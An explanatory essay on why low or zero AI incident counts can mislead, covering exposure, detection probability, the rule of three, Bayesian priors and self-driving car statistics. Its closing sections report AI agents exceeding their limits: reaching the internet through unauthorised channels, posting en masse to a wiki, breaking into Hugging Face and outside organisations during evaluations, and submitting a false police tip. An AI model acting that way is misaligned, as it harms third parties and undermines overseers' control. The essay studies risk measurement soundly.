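# Why low incident rates can mislead about future AI risk

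## What an incident rate measures and what risk means

An incident rate is the number of harmful events divided by the amount of activity, or the length of time, in which they happened. Airlines, hospitals and insurers use such rates to judge how safe something is. People now judge artificial intelligence (AI) the same way, including chatbots, self-driving cars, and AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as moving money or changing software with little human supervision. Their argument is often simply that little will go wrong because little has gone wrong so far.

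Estimating future losses from past ones is reasonable, and insurers have set prices this way for centuries. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method works only when the pattern of losses is stable or changes gradually. When the pattern changes fast, the old rate can make a technology look either safer or more dangerous than it will be.

### A record of the past and a statement about the future

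Specialists use the word "risk" to describe what might happen in the future. *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) starts from "a future activity" and defines risk through its consequences for things that people value. The textbook chapter *What is risk?* adds that the activity runs over a specified period. Put simply, risk is the harm to expect in a coming period, combining how likely each outcome is with how bad it would be. The glossary's examples of such a measure include the expected number of deaths in a year and per 100 million hours of exposure.

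Aven and colleagues also warn that no single number is the risk itself, and that expected harm is informative in some settings but not in others. One certain death and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths have the same expected number of deaths, but hardly anyone would treat them alike.

An incident, for AI, is an event in which a system caused harm or took a seriously unauthorised action. A tally of incidents is history. One can write both the forecast and the history as products, which makes it easier to see how far apart they are:

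Expected future harm = future exposure × future failure rate × average severity

Recorded incidents = past exposure × past failure rate × detection probability

Exposure is the amount of use during which something can go wrong, such as miles driven, queries answered or agent hours. The failure rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone notices them. Severity is the harm an incident does. Detection probability is the chance that somebody notices and records an incident. The observed incident rate, the figure people usually quote, is the number of recorded incidents divided by past exposure. It equals the failure rate multiplied by the detection probability.

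A little algebra joins the two lines:

Expected future harm = recorded incidents × growth in exposure × change in failure rate × (average severity ÷ detection probability)

Here "growth" and "change" are ratios of the future value to the past one. Inferring little future harm from few recorded incidents assumes that the rest of that line stays small, which is sometimes true.

### The terms that can differ

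Exposure is the easiest term to overlook, because a bare count leaves it out. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a count of observed self-driving car crashes becomes an estimate of risk only once somebody defines the opportunity for crashes. The crash reports that US regulators collect from manufacturers do not adjust for miles driven, so a company whose cars drive more will tend to look worse.

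*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares incidents with miles driven in California, where companies testing autonomous vehicles must report their mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents in a public database stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million autonomous miles drifted downwards. The decline was too weak to rule out chance (p = 0.274), so it does not establish that the cars got safer. But someone who saw only the monthly count would have had no reason to consider that possibility.

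A failure rate depends on both the system and the conditions in which it is used. A car that copes with dry suburban streets may do worse in snow, so Lin and colleagues treat the conditions of use as part of any safety claim. AI systems also change, since a developer can replace the model behind a product overnight for every customer at once. Users learn which tasks a chatbot handles well and stop giving it the others, which lowers the failure rate without any improvement in the software.

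An incident rate leaves out severity, which the formula for future harm includes. An embarrassing error and a death each count as one incident. Trout and colleagues see the worst losses growing as companies give AI more consequential work. They cite an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022, which the airline then had to honour. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, with tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts at stake. A handful of cases can't show how the average loss changed. A short record is also a poor guide to that average if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large events account for much of the total.

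Detection probability appears only in the formula for the record. A count misses incidents that nobody sees or reports, and the contents of a catalogue depend on who records them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, states that none of its counts estimates how often such failures occur. One research site supplied the largest block of entries, and vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes appear more often than others. Counts can also be too high. In the US crash data, several reports may concern the same crash, so a tally of reports can exceed the number of crashes.

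### A worked example

Suppose a company runs AI agents for one million hours this year and records ten incidents, but detects only half of those that occur. Then there were twenty incidents, a failure rate of 20 per million hours. The company plans to run the agents for five million hours next year.

| | This year | Next year, same failure rate | Next year, failure rate down 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
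| Exposure (million agent hours) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Failure rate (incidents per million hours) | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Incidents that occur | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| Incidents recorded at 50 per cent detection | 10 | 50 | 5 |

If the agents are exactly as reliable as before, the company should expect 100 incidents. A manager who expected about ten more, based on this year's record, would underestimate the number by a factor of ten. Growth accounts for a factor of five, and incidents that the company missed account for a factor of two.

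Now suppose the failure rate falls by 90 per cent, perhaps because the developer fixed the most common fault. Ten incidents occur, half as many as this year, despite five times the use. Somebody who knew the true figure of 20 and scaled it up for growth would have predicted 100 and raised a false alarm. The manager who expected ten is right, but only because the effects of growth, missed incidents and better software happened to cancel out.

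Neither forecast accounts for severity. If the average incident costs $10,000 this year, the 20 incidents cost $200,000. If the improved agents handle larger sums next year and the average incident costs $50,000, ten incidents will cost $500,000, which is more than double this year's total from half as many incidents.

The number of recorded incidents can also stay the same while the actual number rises. If the failure rate is unchanged, 100 incidents occur. If detection also drops from 50 to 10 per cent because the staff who review the logs cannot keep up, the company again records ten.

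### The same arithmetic with real figures

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to fill in these terms for conversations in which people in the United States turned to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted exposure as the number of such conversations, and harm as the number in which the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

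No company publishes how many conversations show signs of suicidal planning or intent, or what share of the responses are bad, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated both from partial sources. OpenAI had stated that about 0.15 per cent of its active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers combined that figure with estimates of user numbers to arrive at roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They put the share of bad responses at about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent for the rest of the year, as newer models came in. That gives about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

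Exposure tripled while harm per conversation fell to about 0.55 of its earlier level, so total harm rose by a factor of about 1.7. By these estimates, chatbots were getting safer per conversation but doing more harm in total. A search of the AI Incident Database, a catalogue built largely from news reports, found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Anyone who took that sixfold rise for a rise in danger per conversation would have been wrong, because the estimated harm per conversation fell.

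The estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbots, including companion apps popular with teenagers, where behaviour may be quite different. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for plausible errors in their inputs, rising exposure with falling harm per conversation received about 59 per cent of the weight. Nearly a third went to "unclassifiable", and about a tenth to both rising.

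Trout and colleagues built industry-wide indexes of AI incidents and AI use. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but the researchers are open about the weaknesses of their analysis. From 2023 to 2025, use grew about 19-fold and incidents about 3.8-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent. The fall also appeared in 44 of the 45 variants that left out one or two data sources. These results give real but modest support to the reassuring reading.

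The 3.8-fold increase in the incident index supports a claim about frequency. The index has three annual data points and mixes completed harms with blocked attempts at misuse and with lawsuits. Trout and colleagues say that the ratio does not show the absolute level of risk or how losses are spread. If there were 3.8 times as many incidents, average severity would have had to fall by about 74 per cent to keep total harm level. Trout and colleagues give no estimate of average severity, but their reading of the worst cases suggests that severity rose.

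### Base rates and indicators

Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Much of the disagreement about AI comes from the choice of reference class. To estimate the risk from a coding agent with write access to a company's database, one person might look up how often chatbots have caused serious losses, and another how often contractors with the same access have. Both would be using base rates properly, but their estimates could differ widely. Trout and colleagues note that an agent that can delete a codebase poses very different risks from one that gives customers financial advice over the telephone. A single rate for "AI agents" averages over that difference.

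Recorded incidents are a lagging indicator, meaning they count harm after it has happened. In the self-driving data that Abraham and colleagues used, the mean reporting delay was 170 days. A leading indicator measures conditions that tend to come before harm, such as failed safeguards or near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) supports collecting data on near misses because they help separate the probability that a system fails from the probability that a failure leads to harm. A company whose staff catch 99 out of every 100 bad actions by its AI agents will record few incidents, much like a company whose agents seldom attempt bad actions.

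### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the forecasting problem when they make laws about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The abilities of AI systems change within months, while evidence about their effects takes time to gather and major legislation typically takes years. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

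The invented company's ten recorded incidents are compatible with either ten or 100 incidents next year, so strict rules might be wasted effort or overdue. Waiting a year would help show which, but harm could occur in the meantime. That risk may be acceptable when the possible harms are small and reversible, but it is much less acceptable when one event could do enormous damage.

Bengio and colleagues found it well documented that people use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, and that criminals and state-linked groups use it in cyberattacks. They also describe familiar malfunctions, such as fabricated information and flawed code. Even for the well-documented criminal uses of AI-generated content, there was limited systematic data on how common and severe the harms are. There were many recorded cases but few of the totals needed to calculate rates.

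Other risks were much less certain. AI could provide information useful for making biological weapons, and several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. It was hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials still hinders such efforts. Economists disagreed about future job losses. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence came from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This evidence was harder to interpret because of an evaluation gap, the difference between how a system behaves in tests before release and in real use.

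The report draws on evidence published before December 2025, so "current systems" means those of 2025. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic unveiled a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Trout and colleagues say it could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

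## What can be inferred from few or no incidents

The worked example above gave the company's true failure rate, but real companies have to estimate theirs from their incident records. This is difficult when a record has no incidents. Dividing zero incidents by any amount of exposure gives an estimated rate of zero, which is as unreasonable as concluding that a surgeon who has never lost a patient never will.

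### The rule of three

Suppose an AI agent has completed 300 tasks without an incident, and each task was an independent trial with the same chance of failure, p. The chance that one task goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all 300 go well is (1 − p)^300. If p is 1 per cent, that is about 4.9 per cent, so about one in twenty agents with this failure rate would have no incidents after 300 tasks.

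An agent that fails on average once in 200 tasks has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, and one that fails once in 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance. For an agent that fails once in 50 tasks, the chance is only 0.2 per cent, so 300 clean tasks more or less rule out a failure rate that high.

To get a general rule, ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

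(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So:

p ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). After n trials without the event, one can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is at most 3/n. For 300 tasks without an incident, the limit is 1 per cent. The approximation is close even for small samples: for 20 trials it gives 15 per cent, and the exact limit is 14 per cent.

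*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, and the highest limit corresponds to a series of about 25 patients. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call an operation the method of choice based on a single series.

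They also warned against the opposite mistake of taking a small series' high limit as evidence that the operation was more dangerous there. The limit is high because a small series contains little information. The figure 3/n is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, and the true rate may be far lower. Saying that an AI product with no failures in 300 trials "has a 1 per cent failure rate" misreads the rule as badly as saying that the rate is zero.

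The "95 per cent" describes how reliable the method is. If people used it repeatedly on different systems, the limit would be above the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this agent's true rate is below 1 per cent. Calculating that chance would also require an assumption about how good such agents tend to be.

The same reasoning applies to records with a few incidents. With one incident in n trials, the 3 becomes about 4.7. With two it becomes 6.3, and with ten, 17. A first incident therefore raises the upper limit by a little under 60 per cent. That increase is informative, but it hardly justifies reclassifying a system from safe to dangerous.

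### Starting from a prior belief

Someone choosing between two products needs an estimate of each one's failure rate, as well as a limit on it. Bayesian statistics produces this estimate by starting with a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate seemed before the record was observed. It then gives more weight to the rates that would make the record likely and less to the others.

The simplest prior is uniform, with every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally plausible. After n clean trials, the weight on each rate p is proportional to (1 − p)^n, and the average of p under those weights is:

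Estimated chance of failure on the next trial = 1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. For 300 tasks without an incident, it gives an incident rate of 1 in 302, or 0.33 per cent, about a third of the upper limit from the rule of three.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used the rule to judge software development methods. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product on each of eight projects, the rule gives a 10 per cent chance that the ninth product will not be reliable enough. They suspected that even this was optimistic, because the next project may not resemble the earlier ones.

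A uniform prior is an odd starting point, though, because it implies a 50 per cent chance of failure on the first trial, which few people would believe of any product on sale. Other priors that supposedly express ignorance give different answers. After ten clean trials, the chance of failure is 8.3 per cent under Laplace's rule and 4.5 per cent under the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, tried a family of such priors. After ten trials with no events, the 95 per cent upper limit ranged from almost zero to 24 per cent, depending on the prior. After 20 such trials, the highest limit was 13 per cent. They concluded that nobody could call such an analysis objective.

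As a record without failures grows longer, the estimates from Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior get closer in percentage points, but the first remains about twice the second. After 100,000 trials without a failure, they are about 0.001 and 0.0005 per cent. This difference hardly matters for a minor fault, but it is worth arguing about if a failure could kill thousands of people.

Winkler and colleagues preferred priors, or starting beliefs, that use existing knowledge. Their example, borrowed from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, concerns a dye that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15 per cent. Doctors give a new dye to 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The table shows the results for three priors. The middle row is an extra calculation that separates the effect of the prior's average from that of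 its spread.

| Starting belief about the new dye | Estimated risk after 167 clean patients | 95 per cent upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally plausible | 0.59 per cent | 1.8 per cent |
| Average risk 0.15 per cent, moderate spread | 0.12 per cent | 0.36 per cent |
| Average risk 0.15 per cent, probably far safer but possibly much worse | 0.022 per cent | 0.11 per cent |

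Winkler and colleagues used the prior in the bottom row, which puts most of its weight on the new dye being almost harmless and a little on it being several times worse than the old one. Seeing 167 patients without an incident is strong evidence against the dye being that much worse, so the estimate falls about sevenfold. The prior in the middle row puts most of its weight on rates fairly close to the old dye's, and 167 patients are too few to distinguish between them.

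Two doctors could therefore start with the same estimate of the average risk, see the same data, and still end up with estimates more than a factor of five apart. Similarly, someone who thinks a new AI model is probably fine, with a small chance of a glaring flaw, should take a lot of comfort from a first month without incidents, much more than someone who expects a moderate rate of failure should.

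Winkler and colleagues had a personal reason to doubt that skipping the prior and using the upper limit is the safest choice. The newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. Hers was the first positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The family wanted to know how likely she was to have the disorder. That depended on how often the test gave false positives, and before her result it had given none.

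The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that upper limit gives a 1.8 per cent chance that the baby was ill. Winkler and colleagues consulted medical experts, settled on a prior and estimated the rate at 1 in 14,000, which raised the chance to 5.3 per cent. The supposedly cautious figure therefore made the illness look about a third as likely as their best estimate did. A company that overstates how often its AI monitoring system raises false alarms could similarly dismiss a real one.

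*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining several probabilities, each set at its rule-of-three limit, compounds the pessimism beyond the intended 5 per cent level.

### How much silence counts

Anyone who would treat an AI disaster as evidence that AI is dangerous has to treat a year without one as some evidence that it isn't. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a short proof in a passage quoted by the economics site Econlib. Before looking, a person's estimate of a danger must be a weighted average of what they would estimate after seeing a sign of it and after seeing none. If a sign would raise the estimate, the lack of one has to lower it. People who distrust a record with few or no incidents often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which is therefore wrong if taken literally.

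In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober used the likelihood ratio to measure how much evidence an observation provides. An observation favours whichever of two hypotheses made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities shows how strongly. In one of his examples, failing to find a fossil of an intermediate form is very weak evidence against the claim that two species share an ancestor, because fossils form so rarely that the search would probably have failed whether or not the claim was true.

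For a quiet record, the ratio is:

Likelihood ratio = probability of no incidents if the risk is high ÷ probability of no incidents if the risk is low

Suppose a technology has either a 10 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, and the two seem equally likely at first. Five years pass without an accident. The probability of that is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, if the risk is high, and 0.999^5, or 99.5 per cent, if it is low. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.59. Multiplying the earlier odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives new odds of 0.59 to 1, so the probability that the risk is high falls from 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

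| Quiet years | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the risk is high | Chance of an accident next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 per cent | 5.1 per cent |
| 5 | 0.59 | 37 per cent | 3.8 per cent |
| 10 | 0.35 | 26 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| 20 | 0.12 | 11 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
| 30 | 0.04 | 4 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

Five quiet years should reassure people a little. They cut next year's expected risk by about a quarter, but it is still nearly 40 times what it would be if the low figure were certain. The probability that the high figure is right falls to 5 per cent after about 28 quiet years.

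A single accident would have far more effect, because it is 100 times as probable under the high risk as under the low one. If it came in the sixth year, the probability of the high risk would rise from 37 per cent to 98 per cent. When events are rare, quiet years do little to show which hypothesis is right, because most years will be quiet under either one.

A record with no incidents can be strong evidence against a high failure rate but weak evidence against a low one. Suppose a company's agents have worked for a million hours without deleting a customer's files. If they deleted files once every 10,000 hours on average, there should have been about 100 cases by now, and the chance of seeing none would be negligible, so the company can rule out that rate. If they deleted files once every ten million hours, the chance of seeing none would be about 90 per cent, so the record is little evidence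 against that rate.

The argument also requires that somebody has looked for incidents. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) gives the example of a cabin in the snow, where a lack of bear tracks is evidence that no bear has visited, since a bear would probably have left some. Seeing no tracks is not evidence if the cabin's owner never goes outside to check, or if a friend covers up any bear tracks. In both cases the owner would see no tracks whether or not a bear had come, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Stephens also says that if nobody has looked for a drug's harmful side effects, the lack of reports is not even slight evidence that it has none.

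If people notice only some accidents, a period with no reported accidents is still evidence of low risk, but weaker evidence than if they noticed them all. In the two-hypothesis example, five years without a reported accident lower the probability of the high-risk hypothesis to 44 per cent if people notice half of all accidents, compared with 37 per cent if they notice every one.

### How much clean experience is enough

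In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a single death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has since logged driverless miles on the scale of 275 million.

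That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The requirement also depends on the level of confidence people want. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for vehicle components, and at that level about 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

Kalra and Paddock also asked harder questions, and asked them about injuries and crashes as well as deaths.

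| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than for human drivers, after a run with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20 per cent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

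Crashes are common enough that a modest fleet can drive the miles needed to estimate their rate in a reasonable time. Deaths are about 170 times rarer, so estimating their rate takes proportionally more miles. A product's clean record can therefore be good evidence about everyday harm long before it is good evidence about the worst harm.

Small improvements are even harder to demonstrate. If self-driving cars were only 5 per cent less deadly than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show it. The human death rate they are compared with also changes over time. On US roads, it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

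Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy of such a system would wait an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

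Cost is less of an obstacle for consumer software. A million copies running continuously would accumulate ten billion hours in about 14 months, and popular AI products have far more than a million users. Such heavy use makes it easier to learn from experience, and if no incidents occur, that is evidence that the risk is low. But members of the public, rather than testers, are exposed to anything that goes wrong in the meantime.

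Finding and fixing faults shortens the testing needed less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli studied an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

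Engineers can also write several versions of a program and use the majority's output, so that one version's error does no harm. This is most reliable when the versions fail independently, but different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are unrelated, any two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of one program, versions failed together much more often than if their failures had been unrelated.

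Butler and Finelli show how a clean test record could hide a tendency to fail together. Suppose two versions of a program fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely pass without a joint failure, and the testers might well conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then estimate the system's failure rate at about three in ten billion hours, when the true rate was over 300 times higher. A company that has one AI model check another's work could make the same mistake if both models misread the same unusual request.

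Littlewood and Strigini asked how much longer a system will keep working, given how long it has worked so far. Suppose that failures arrive at a constant rate λ, so that the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). Start with every value of λ equally plausible, and let the system run for t₀ hours without failing. Averaging over the values of λ, weighted by how well each predicts the clean run, gives:

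Chance of another t hours without failure = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without an incident, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It has a 91 per cent chance of lasting another 100 and a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000. An even chance of lasting another billion hours would require a billion hours already completed without an incident. If the company in the earlier example had recorded no incidents in its first million agent hours and then planned five million more, the formula would give it a one-in-six chance of another year without an incident.

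Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since people usually know something about a system before they run it. So they calculated what someone would have to believe before a test to reach a given conclusion after it. In one of their examples, an engineer tests a program for 1,000 hours, sees no failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. The engineer must already have put that chance at 46 per cent, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

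### What these calculations take for granted

All these results treat the trials as independent, the system as unchanging and the record as complete.

Trials are not independent when they repeat the same test. If an agent's 300 clean tasks consist of 30 kinds of request, each tried ten times with trivial changes in wording, they may provide only as much evidence as 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Running a million copies of one model raises the same problem, since a request that causes one copy to fail may well cause the others to fail. The limit also applies only if the trials resemble later use.

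A clean record applies only to the version of the system that produced it, because an update can remove old faults or add new ones. If people record only half of all incidents, a clean record supports an upper limit on the incident rate of about 6/n instead of 3/n.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini about the RAND calculation. Strigini thought its conclusion was right for somebody whose only evidence of safety is how far the cars have driven without an accident. Engineers usually have other evidence, such as the record of similar products, a simple design or a mathematical proof that part of a program meets its specification. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini expected a combination of such evidence to justify somewhat more confidence than testing alone, but far less than the strictest standards require.

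Engineers can also reduce the confidence they need in software by relying on it less. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had performed. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to achieve it with separate safety equipment.

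## Incidents that nobody sees or reports

The upper limit of 3/n assumes that every incident was recorded. An incident is recorded only if somebody notices that something went wrong, recognises that an AI system caused it, tells people outside the organisation, and enters it in a database.

### From the event to the database

A minor incident from 2026 shows how this happens. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, it filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, labelled as spam.

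The evidence was available from the start, but a false tip from an AI system looks much like one from a person. Other incidents are recorded only in logs that nobody reads.

People who notice an incident may keep it to themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known about the agents' activity on the wiki for weeks, as Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune.

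Even public incidents go unrecorded if the people who keep the list don't hear about them. The AI Incident Database relies on the press, so it contains too few minor events and too many famous ones.

The detection probability, d, is the product of the chances that an incident gets past each step. Suppose people notice half of all incidents, recognise AI as the cause in 80 per cent of those, and disclose a quarter of the ones they recognise. If half of the disclosed cases enter a database, d is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. These numbers are invented to show how moderate losses at several steps can leave only a small share of incidents in the database.

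If each task fails with probability p, it produces a recorded incident with probability p × d. The rule of three therefore limits p × d, rather than p, to about 3/n, and the upper limit on the failure rate becomes:

p ≈ 3/(n·d)

If d is 5 per cent, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 tasks without a recorded incident is 20 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The table shows the effect on a longer record.

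| Detection probability | Upper limit on the failure rate after 10,000 tasks with no recorded incident | Tasks with no recorded incident needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 3,000 |
| 50 per cent | 0.06 per cent | 6,000 |
| 10 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 30,000 |
| 1 per cent | 3 per cent | 300,000 |

We can't work out d from a clean record. If a million tasks produce no recorded incidents, p × d is probably below 3 in a million, but that could mean either that failures are very rare or that people very rarely record them. The value of d is also different for the developer and the public. A developer that reads its own logs only has to notice an incident, while the public also depends on the developer to disclose it. A year with no recorded incidents should therefore reassure the developer more than it reassures the public.

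The formula also treats every incident as equally easy to detect. In practice, a quiet data leak is easier to miss than a fatal crash. If nobody could detect a certain kind of incident, d would be zero for that kind, and no amount of experience without a reported incident would put an upper limit on its rate.

### A test with self-driving cars

Measuring d requires a second, nearly complete record of incidents. Few AI products have one, but self-driving cars in California do, because companies that test them on public roads must report collisions within ten days or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the press-based entries on self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

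California received between 1 and 22 collision reports each month. The database gained at most four incidents in any month, and none in 54 per cent of months.

The two monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 means they rose and fell in perfect step and 0 means they had no linear relationship. The database count therefore accounts for only about 1.5 per cent (0.123 squared) of the variation in collision reports. Slow reporting explains little of the mismatch. When Abraham and colleagues shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the correlation never rose above 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

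They also sorted each month into one of six phases, borrowing the idea from the way public health agencies track epidemics. A type of incident can be absent from the record, rare, or expanding rapidly. It can settle at a steady level, with or without effective countermeasures, or become rare again because the countermeasures work. The two series fell into the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

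kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the database was almost useless for working out which phase the collision reports were in.

Abraham and colleagues named the phase with no incidents on record "No Evidenced Occurrence" to signal that a lack of recorded incidents is not evidence that none happened, since incidents may go undetected. That is too strong as a general principle, because a lack of reports is some evidence of safety when people are looking properly. But the caution was justified in this case, because California received at least one collision report in each of the 46 months that the database had in this phase.

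The 54 per cent is not a miss rate, because the two series cover different things. The press entries include Teslas with a human supervising and some cars outside California, while many collisions that a company must report to the state would never make the news. The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because Abraham and colleagues put the overlap at 85 months but the dates they give span only 74. Even so, a database that is empty in half the months is a poor guide to how often the cars collide.

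The database is more useful to somebody who reads the entries instead of counting them. Using the database and their knowledge of the industry, Abraham and colleagues could identify the arrival in California of Waymo's cars in 2016 and its rival Cruise in 2022, and the October 2023 incident that led Cruise to leave the market. A statistical search for sudden shifts did worse. It found five in the collision reports and three in the database, and only two matched.

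### The transcript searches of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company found out. In late May, an internal team had seen agents communicating through an unauthorised channel and using the internet, which they should not have had access to. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security investigation. Those leading it did not know about the agents' communications, and cybersecurity testing resumed after repairs.

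The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff had seen the first signs. It had also failed to preserve about 10 per cent of the logs of the agents' activity, according to Fortune (2026).

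The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching the transcripts of its own past cybersecurity tests on 23 July. A transcript is a log of what a model wrote and did during a run. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs in which the model could have had internet access. Within a day, Anthropic found three unauthorised intrusions into outside organisations, the earliest from April. The intrusions involved six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation.

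Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests had known that the models could reach the internet. Anthropic initially managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

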